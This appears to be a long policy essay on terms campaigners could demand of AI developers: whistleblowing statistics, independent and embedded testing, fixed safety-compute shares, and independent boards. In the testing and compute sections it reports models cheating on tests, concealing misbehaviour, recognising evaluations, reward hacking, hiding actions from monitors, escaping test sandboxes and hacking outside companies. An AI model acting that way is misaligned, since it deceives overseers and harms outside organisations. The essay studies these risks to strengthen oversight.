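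An employee may also be unable to enforce the promise. Most American technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at will, and AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that clearly makes its ban on retaliation legally binding beyond what statutes already require. Although AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive in the industry, it still advises staff at any of these companies to see an independent lawyer before they report something serious.

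### Terms that would give publication more force

#### Outcome data

A campaign could ask each company to publish, by a fixed date every year, how many whistleblowing reports it received, how many were anonymous, how many it upheld and how long it took to handle them. It could also ask how many whistleblowers complained of retaliation and how many left within a year. Publishing such figures is common elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, 54% published whistleblowing statistics.

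A company with no internal reports may have no problems, or its staff may not trust the reporting system. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than a thousand American companies found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it is a good reason for campaigners not to punish a company for a high count. Publishing small counts could expose individuals, so the company might report "fewer than five" where necessary.

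Anthropic has come closest to accepting such a demand. It has promised to monitor compliance with its whistleblowing policy, and it once shared some information about the use of its whistleblowing system in a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR.

For frameworks, the equivalent is a yearly list of every threshold a model reached, the safeguards in place at the time, who approved the decision and where the company failed to follow its own rules. Anthropic set a useful precedent in October 2024 by admitting lapses, such as tests that were three days late, which no outsider could have known about. But if campaigners treat every admitted lapse as a scandal, companies will stop admitting them.

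#### Outside reporting channels

The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted staff to be able to take concerns to an independent expert body, but OpenAI's policy offers only public authorities. A company could contract with such a body and release its staff from confidentiality when they speak to it. AIWI's Third Opinion service already lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, but they cannot reveal confidential information.

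Executives worry about losing trade secrets, but the outside body could reduce that risk by signing a confidentiality agreement. Anyone could ask the body to confirm that the contract exists. The company would give up more than it does by publishing a policy, because it would no longer control who hears about a problem first.

Campaigners could also demand that companies publish the agreements they give to departing staff, and release former staff in writing from any promise not to criticise the company. Former employees could then compare the published terms with what they signed. At OpenAI, a published whistleblowing policy that omitted exit terms would not have addressed the main threat to anyone thinking of speaking up.

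#### Dated change logs

Anthropic's RSP page is a good model. It lists eight versions with the date each took effect, and for four of them it provides a "redline", a copy with every change marked. The May 2025 redline marks an edit to a single footnote. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. After the edit, it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Few readers would have noticed this change from the new version alone.

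The list has no redline for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026 that dropped the pause promise. Marked-up text is hard to follow when a company replaces most of a document, so a campaign should also ask for a table showing whether the company has kept, changed or dropped each old commitment.

The log should cover whistleblowing policies too, and the public version should be the one in force. Anthropic gave its staff the revised policy on reporting RSP breaches in February 2026 but did not post it until March 24, so the public copy was out of date for at least three weeks. Campaigners could demand that Anthropic publish each policy on the day it takes effect, which would close that gap and take the company almost no effort.

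## Demands for independent testing before deployment

A developer that publishes its own test results has chosen the tests, run them and decided what to report. Campaigners therefore ask for independent testing, but companies can grant it in very different ways. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, found that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had only seven days with an earlier version of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Both arrangements would satisfy a campaign demand that asked only for "third-party testing".

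### The terms a company can vary

The developer usually chooses the tester and sometimes also pays it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for assessments led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody embedded in an AI company should have other significant business with it. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access and free tokens for using their models.

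The time allowed for testing has varied too. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, METR had 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release that August and spent three weeks evaluating it. METR did not say how long it had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model it reported on in June 2026.

Testers can have roughly three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, and white-box access lets them examine its weights and internal workings. Testers also need information about how the model was developed, since they could have the weights and still know nothing about what went wrong in training. A light check may be enough for a small update to an existing model, but a new and more capable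 model needs more thorough testing.

OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Even so, METR could not get a reliable result from its main test, which estimates the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR therefore relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement.

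METR had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and it took some comfort from how easy this was to spot. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would want to know whether training had fixed the problem or had taught the model to evade monitoring. It said a traditional test before release could not settle this, because the tester would need deep access to internal systems. Developers can partly meet this need by sharing documents and making staff available. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees.

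Testers may not see the version that customers will use, as happened with OpenAI's o1. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In early 2026, Apollo examined near-final versions of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. METR's predecessor had complained in 2023 that it had not seen the final version of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its statement that a reliable judgment would require testing the final version and having a chance to train the model further itself.

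Companies also use unreleased models internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", but could not have made them robust against the companies' countermeasures. A demand limited to tests before public release would not have covered this risk.

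Testers' right to publish matters as much as their access. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

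Finally, a bad test result may not stop a release. METR (2026) found in May that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model in February 2026 anyway. None of the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced seems to let a tester delay a release.

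### Government testers

UK AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work with companies under voluntary agreements. They ran their first joint evaluation in 2024, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they tested its biological, cyber and software abilities and found that users could get round its safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given both bodies early access to o3. CAISI tested the model's cyber and biological abilities, and UK AISI tested its chemical abilities as well.

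OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more thorough test. In July 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how OpenAI had built it. CAISI then attacked the released system and found two new vulnerabilities. It first thought OpenAI's other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting them. On further analysis it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites.

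This is OpenAI's account of its own good behaviour, but the finding is specific and unflattering. It came from work on a product that customers could already use, so a campaign that wants tests finished before release has to ask for that explicitly.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a longer period and can follow a model's development as well as test the result. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic promised such outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), compared the evaluators to bank supervisors and wanted them to check whether a company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess both training processes and finished models.

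The term "employee-like" doesn't specify what kind of employee, and the companies and evaluators spent the next month arguing about it. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. On October 14, METR proposed its own terms, including private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about any limits or redactions.

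#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its terms the next day, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets them out. The six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

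METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has created two lower tiers, and evaluators on the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started on that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. In mid-October Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, although it had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator weeks before.

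#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From July 21 to August 11, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent a researcher to attack its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that stayed in the building. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the testers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the testers have not verified this.

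On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded evaluations. Zvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
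| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027 | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

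OpenAI offered the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve individual team members and choose which of its staff the teams spoke to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Apollo's terms are somewhat better than this suggests. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to attest to something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal.

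Zvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the work but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to staff conversations on Slack, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised much more, and that nobody had a good answer.

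#### By December

Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by the start of December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed that the law require them. METR had also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5 (METR, *Updates*). OpenAI had four signed agreements, and Apollo's four months had barely begun.

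Zvi is right about Altman's pledge. Employees are not limited to short projects on topics agreed in advance, and the agreements omit the function Amodei put first, checking whether the company keeps its commitments. OpenAI can still reply that this is only a first phase. It connected the agreements to the White House accord, which requires an outside auditor but not employee-like access, so it may meet the weaker promise and quietly drop the stronger one.

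### Objections to outside testing

A tester may hesitate to criticise a company that can decline to invite it back. Donations reduce a tester's need for the company's money, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but donations can't secure access. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet five months after METR's critical review of the February risk report, which is some evidence that criticism need not end the relationship. But METR is unusually well known, and a smaller organisation might not risk criticising a developer. A multi-year contract would protect it better than the company's goodwill.

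Even a brave tester may have too few people for the job. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security consultant as saying "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face was also short-staffed. Three outsiders had six days on site, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the outputs of the agents they used often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident.

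CAISI and the pilot teams at OpenAI found serious flaws despite having few people or little time. A short test can reveal a flaw in a system, but it is weak evidence that there are no others, so a company that advertises a clean result from a two-week test deserves scepticism.

More time won't help if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. In May 2026, Apollo reported more of this "evaluation awareness" in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had seen before. METR (2026) thought the same problem might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low. Testers can respond by studying how models behave outside tests. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, which requires the company's own records. Evaluation awareness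 is therefore a much stronger objection to black-box tests than to embedded evaluators.

Companies worry that outside evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, and thieves may also target the evaluators. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI's rule that devices stay in the building and Anthropic's decision to withhold its model architecture are both reasonable responses, provided that testers may explain how such limits affect their conclusions.

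Tests can also cause harm. Some cyber evaluations lower a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities, and in August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. Claude models had also escaped from test environments and got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations in July. That was a sensible precaution, but if a company may stop an outside test and still release the model on schedule, an unsafe test becomes a reason to release with less scrutiny. The release should wait until testers can resume safely.

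### From "allow independent testing" to a demand

OpenAI has allowed independent testing for years, so a campaign that demanded it in those words would win nothing new. The record gives some idea of what each added term would cost. A requirement of 30 days before release would rule out the seven days for GPT-4.5 and, by a day or two, the four weeks for GPT-5. Reasoning records and a version with fewer safeguards should be easier to win, because OpenAI gave METR both for GPT-5.6 Sol. A free hand to publish would be new at OpenAI, though Anthropic has nearly granted it. A delay after a bad result would be new at both. With illustrative numbers, the demand might read:

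> By March 31, 2027, OpenAI will sign two-year contracts with two testing organisations that take no payment from it and do no other business with it. OpenAI will choose the first, and the first will choose the second. At least 30 days before OpenAI releases a model under a new name or number, it will give both testers the exact version it plans to release, a copy with the safeguards off, full reasoning records, its own test results and records of the model's internal use. The testers may interview any willing employee in private. OpenAI may remove trade secrets, security details and personal data from their reports, but not conclusions, and the testers may describe what it removed. The testers will publish their reports by the day of release. If either tester finds that the safeguards fall short of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, or can't reach a conclusion, OpenAI will wait 30 more days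 and publish a written reply before it releases the model. If anyone halts a test for safety reasons, the waiting period pauses until the test resumes. OpenAI breaks this commitment if it releases a model before the required waiting period ends.

The public could check the contracts, the reports and the release date, and the testers would check the rest. OpenAI could still release a model that both testers considered dangerous, after waiting 60 days and publishing an embarrassing reply. A veto would constrain it more, but OpenAI would be much less likely to agree to one, and few testers would want sole responsibility for blocking a product worth billions. The delay would still be a real sacrifice, because a rival may release a better model within weeks.

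Counting an inconclusive test result as a bad one gives OpenAI a reason to provide whatever the testers need. At Anthropic, the same rule would have delayed Claude Opus 4.6 for a month after Apollo declined to assess it. The rule also gives cautious testers a lot of power, since they could delay a release just by remaining unsure. A campaign could limit this power by requiring testers to explain publicly what evidence would have settled the question.

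The phrase "exact version" is likely to cause the most practical trouble. If a late safety fix restarted the 30 days, engineers would have a reason not to fix the fault. The campaign could propose that testers get seven days to check a small change, and that they decide which changes count as small. The ban on payment also restricts the choice of testers to organisations with donors or public money, and few of those have the skills.

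This demand does not cover models that OpenAI keeps for its own use, because they have no release date to count back from. To cover them, a campaign would need to ask for standing access like METR's at Anthropic.

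## Demands for a fixed share of compute, staff or spending

Campaigners can ask a company to promise to devote a fixed share of its computing power ("compute"), staff or spending to safety. An evaluator with standing access to the company could find out how much of each goes into safety.

A fixed share is easy to remember and to compare across companies, and a company can't meet the demand by publishing a document. Meeting it should also require the company to give something up. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

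A percentage means little until people know what counts as safety work, what total it is a percentage of, and who can inspect the records. OpenAI did not specify most of this when it promised 20% of its compute for safety work in 2023.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the compute pledge. In the first, the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the second, it pledges "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the whole problem of making such systems follow human intent, which OpenAI expected many teams to work on. It was therefore unclear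 whether all the compute was for the new team.

The words "to date" limited OpenAI's pledge to 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. They were easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post left them out when it reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years".

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI disbanded the group, which had about 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team who said it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%,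 which could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If the five are right, the four-year pledge was poorly protected because it depended partly on Sutskever's standing in the company.

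OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and promised rigorous testing, but by Fortune's account they didn't address the missing compute. OpenAI said it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research arm. That made the pledge harder to check, because there was no longer a single team whose budget anyone could compare with the 20%. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

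A later estimate puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute. It comes from a New Yorker investigation, as summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. Which total the percentage refers to is unclear from the summary.

### Twenty percent of what?

Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute in the first year and its use triples every year. Over four years it uses 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, or 40 in all.

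| What the company promises to safety | Units over four years | Share of all 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's compute, spread over four years | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| The same 0.2 units again every year | 0.8 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 8 | 20% |

OpenAI's wording fits the first row best, though a casual reader could easily have expected the last, which would provide forty times as much compute. Even the first row would give safety 5% of the company's compute in the first year if the company spread the 0.2 units evenly, but by the fourth year the same amount would be less than 0.2%.

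A team that received 1–2% in the first year would therefore be behind schedule if the compute were spread evenly, but not if most of it were left until the end. On that reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise. If its compute has grown at close to the assumed rate, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is now a very small part of the total, and OpenAI could provide it without slowing any other project.

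Anthropic's accounts suggest that tripling is a plausible assumption. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives its computing and infrastructure costs as $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. These costs include serving customers, and spending isn't the same as compute. Still, if Anthropic had promised safety work a fixed sum equal to 20% of these costs in the first half of 2025, that sum would have equaled only about 5% of them a year later.

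### One third, and the 6% that Anthropic reports

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least one third of AI research budgets to go to safety, because they thought safety research was lagging behind work on making AI more capable. A share of each year's budget grows with the company, so this proposal avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's pledge. It would still need rules for what belongs in the research budget and what counts as safety.

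Anthropic has published one figure that allows a rough comparison. In September 2026 it disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the sample to July 13–20 but describes the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. This conflict shows that a percentage's denominator can be misreported even when the company has supplied it.

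To raise safety's share from 6% to a third, Anthropic would have to move about 27% of its research compute from other work to safety, a more than fivefold increase. That would probably slow its next model considerably. The true gap may be smaller, because Anthropic classified work that served both safety and capability equally as capability work. Anthropic also warned, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

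The 6% also excludes the chips used to answer customers' requests, so it doesn't describe Anthropic's computing as a whole. If research used, hypothetically, half of all the company's compute, safety would get 3% of the total. Anthropic measured the figure itself, over a single week, which makes it weak evidence about a year.

Anthropic has disclosed less about its spending. The draft prospectus did not state how much the company had spent on safety research. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks, but that phrase is too vague to check.

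### Counting people

Staff transfers are easier to see than compute allocation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers had also rotated out of model training, and product teams had stopped work on most new features.

Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers to safety work started in April, as Fortune (2026) noted, and was temporary. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* still reported that the company "is seconding" 150 engineers, which could easily lead readers to conclude that Anthropic had 150 more people working on safety in September.

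The jobs they moved to are also hard to classify. Better security can stop a thief from taking a dangerous model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company with no interest in safety would want some of it. Reliability and privacy work may have little to do with the dangers campaigners worry about. Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 worked on each task.

A second round followed in November. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The dozens who had already moved came mainly from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models, so this round is better evidence of a sacrifice than the loan of product engineers. But the moves coincided with a delay to Anthropic's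 next model, so some of those people may have had less to do in their old jobs.

Outsiders cannot easily turn these numbers into a share. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months. That works out to somewhat more than 5,000 employees, so 100 people would be about 2%. An outsider would also need to know how many people worked on safety before, and whether Anthropic refilled the jobs they left. OpenAI's Superalignment team had plenty of skilled people but lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas.

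Headcount may also become a less useful measure as AI does more of the research. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal research and engineering platform at any one time. A company could meet a demand that a third of its researchers work on safety while assigning most of its agents to capability.

### Relabelling and work that serves both ends

A company can raise its safety share by counting more kinds of work as safety, without changing what anyone does. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for research on future superintelligent systems, in addition to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safer. When Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in 2024, they put much more emphasis on testing models already in development. Such testing may well be the better use of resources, but if OpenAI counted that work towards the 20%, it could get much closer to its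 target with what it would have done anyway.

Much research improves both safety and capability. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its main reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises for rewards, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from broken tasks to reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task. Repairing them should make the model less likely to cheat, and probably also makes it better at the tasks, which is what customers pay for.

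The rule for counting such projects can affect the reported share more than the actual spending does. Suppose 6% of a company's research compute goes to work that is only about safety and another 20% to work that is partly about safety. The company could report 6% by leaving out the mixed work, 16% by counting half of it, or 26% by counting all of it. Anthropic's rule gives the lowest figure for evenly mixed work, which makes it a good default for a campaign, though it gives a company no credit for useful research that also improves its products.

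A share also leaves out what a company gives up for safety. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. It lost the benefit of that compute, which would normally still count as capability work.

The amount a company spends on safety is also a poor guide to the results. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer than necessary. The monitors' compute and the reviewers' hours could still all count towards a safety share. OpenAI's Superalignment team received only a fraction of the compute it had been promised but published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, though more compute might have produced much more.

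### Terms for an auditable share

A company should define safety work in writing before the period the definition covers. It could sort its projects into safety, capability and mixed work and publish a figure for each, with security on a separate line because it also protects the company's property. If the company later changed the definition, it would have to recalculate the previous year's figures so that readers could tell new spending from relabelled work.

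A campaign could define the denominator as all the compute used for research and development in the same quarter, on owned or rented chips. The measure should reflect how much computing the chips can do, because counting chips would let a company give its oldest ones to the safety team. A second figure could include the compute used to serve customers. A company that wants to keep its total from rivals could publish the percentages and show the total only to the auditor.

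A report within 30 days of each quarter's end would match the quarterly schedule on which OpenAI set its compute budgets. The report would cover the whole quarter, so a company couldn't choose a favourable week. A company that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next quarter, which would prevent it from leaving nearly all the safety work until year four.

The auditor would need records of which projects used which chips, and permission to question the people who ran them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that its embedded evaluators monitor measures such as compute allocation, so it has at least accepted the principle. Access may be the difficulty, since Zvi argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators were still not getting all the access they had been promised. An accounting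 firm could check the totals, but would need help from AI researchers to judge whether a project labelled "alignment" was actually alignment work.

A campaign also has to choose the percentage, and without audited figures it can't tell whether 10% would change anything at a particular company. It could first ask for two quarters of audited reports, then demand a minimum above the reported share. The company would have a reason to report a low share in those quarters, since that would make the later minimum easier to meet, so the auditor should look for safety work labeled as something else as well as other work labeled as safety.

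## Demands for independent boards, trusts and nonprofit control

A demand such as a quota for safety research settles a decision in advance, but campaigners can't foresee many of the most important decisions. In 2023, few campaigners would have thought to ask OpenAI what it would do if its agents broke into another company's systems, as they did in July 2026. So campaigners also ask for structures such as an independent board, a trust or a nonprofit parent that can overrule managers when something unforeseen happens. DeepMind's staff, for example, wanted an independent ethics body from Google.

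Anthropic gave a similar reason for creating its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company argued that corporate law pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests, because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them. The public bears much of the risk from AI but has no vote. Anthropic expected the trust to deal mainly with extreme events, not daily business.

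Five tests show how much power such a body has:

- Who appoints its members? Managers who choose their own overseers will probably choose people they get on with.
- Who can remove the members or abolish the body?
- What does it see, and does it see it before or after managers decide?
- What can it block without anyone else's agreement?
- Who pays its members and staff?

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

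Until 2025 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. That October, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. State attorneys general, whom campaigners had lobbied, require the Foundation to focus on safety and security.

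This is a lot of formal power, but the people who hold it are not very independent of the company. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. A director who approved a launch in one role is unlikely to veto it in the other.

Investors can't dismiss the Foundation's directors, but OpenAI could still try to renegotiate the terms. Fried said it wouldn't surprise him if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure hindered a stock-market listing. He was less worried about OpenAI dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the veto remained.

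The committee can veto only decisions that reach it. If the safety warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed before the 2026 hacking incidents never reached it, the veto offered no protection. A campaign should therefore ask OpenAI which warnings managers have to pass on to the committee. It should also ask whether any committee member owns shares in the company or takes fees from it.

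### November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's old board used its power to fire Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. It said it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped design, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

OpenAI's board reversed its decision to fire Altman after five days. The firing threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion, and many of the staff held equity. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor, while Microsoft and venture capitalists pressed for Altman's return. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

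The board had formal power, since its rules allowed it to dismiss the chief executive without a vote by investors, but it lacked the effective power to make the dismissal last. Although staff and investors had no legal right to reverse the decision, OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff, who had somewhere else to go. The five tests mostly measure formal power. To judge effective power, a campaigner also has to ask who could force the body to reverse a decision by making it too damaging to uphold.

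The episode is weaker evidence against a narrower power, such as the power to delay a release. Firing a popular chief executive is about the most drastic thing a board can do. Delaying one model by a month would put much less of the staff's wealth at risk, so fewer of them would have a reason to revolt. OpenAI's committee now has something like this power, but vetoing a product worth billions could create the same kind of pressure.

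### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so managers have no direct say over who joins. The trustees own no Anthropic stock and earn nothing from the trust's single Class T share, which removes one conflict of interest. But in its 2023 description, Anthropic did not explain who pays the trustees or whether they have their own staff.

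Anthropic's trust elects directors, who oversee the chief executive and can dismiss him. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust itself "could not remove the CEO or President", or any other employee.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on April 2 gives the trust some further rights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and then send it to the board and the trust, along with staff feedback, so the trustees usually learn of a decision after managers have made it.

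An important exception applies when Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model because rivals' models already pose much of the same danger. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This is a real veto in a situation where a company would be tempted to excuse itself. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a "major" part. The board can also change the policy after only consulting the trust, so it could remove the veto without the trustees' consent. The trust couldn't have used these rules to block a change such as the removal of the pause promise in February, though it could have replaced directors it had elected.

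A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic designed. AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

### What the stock-market listing changed

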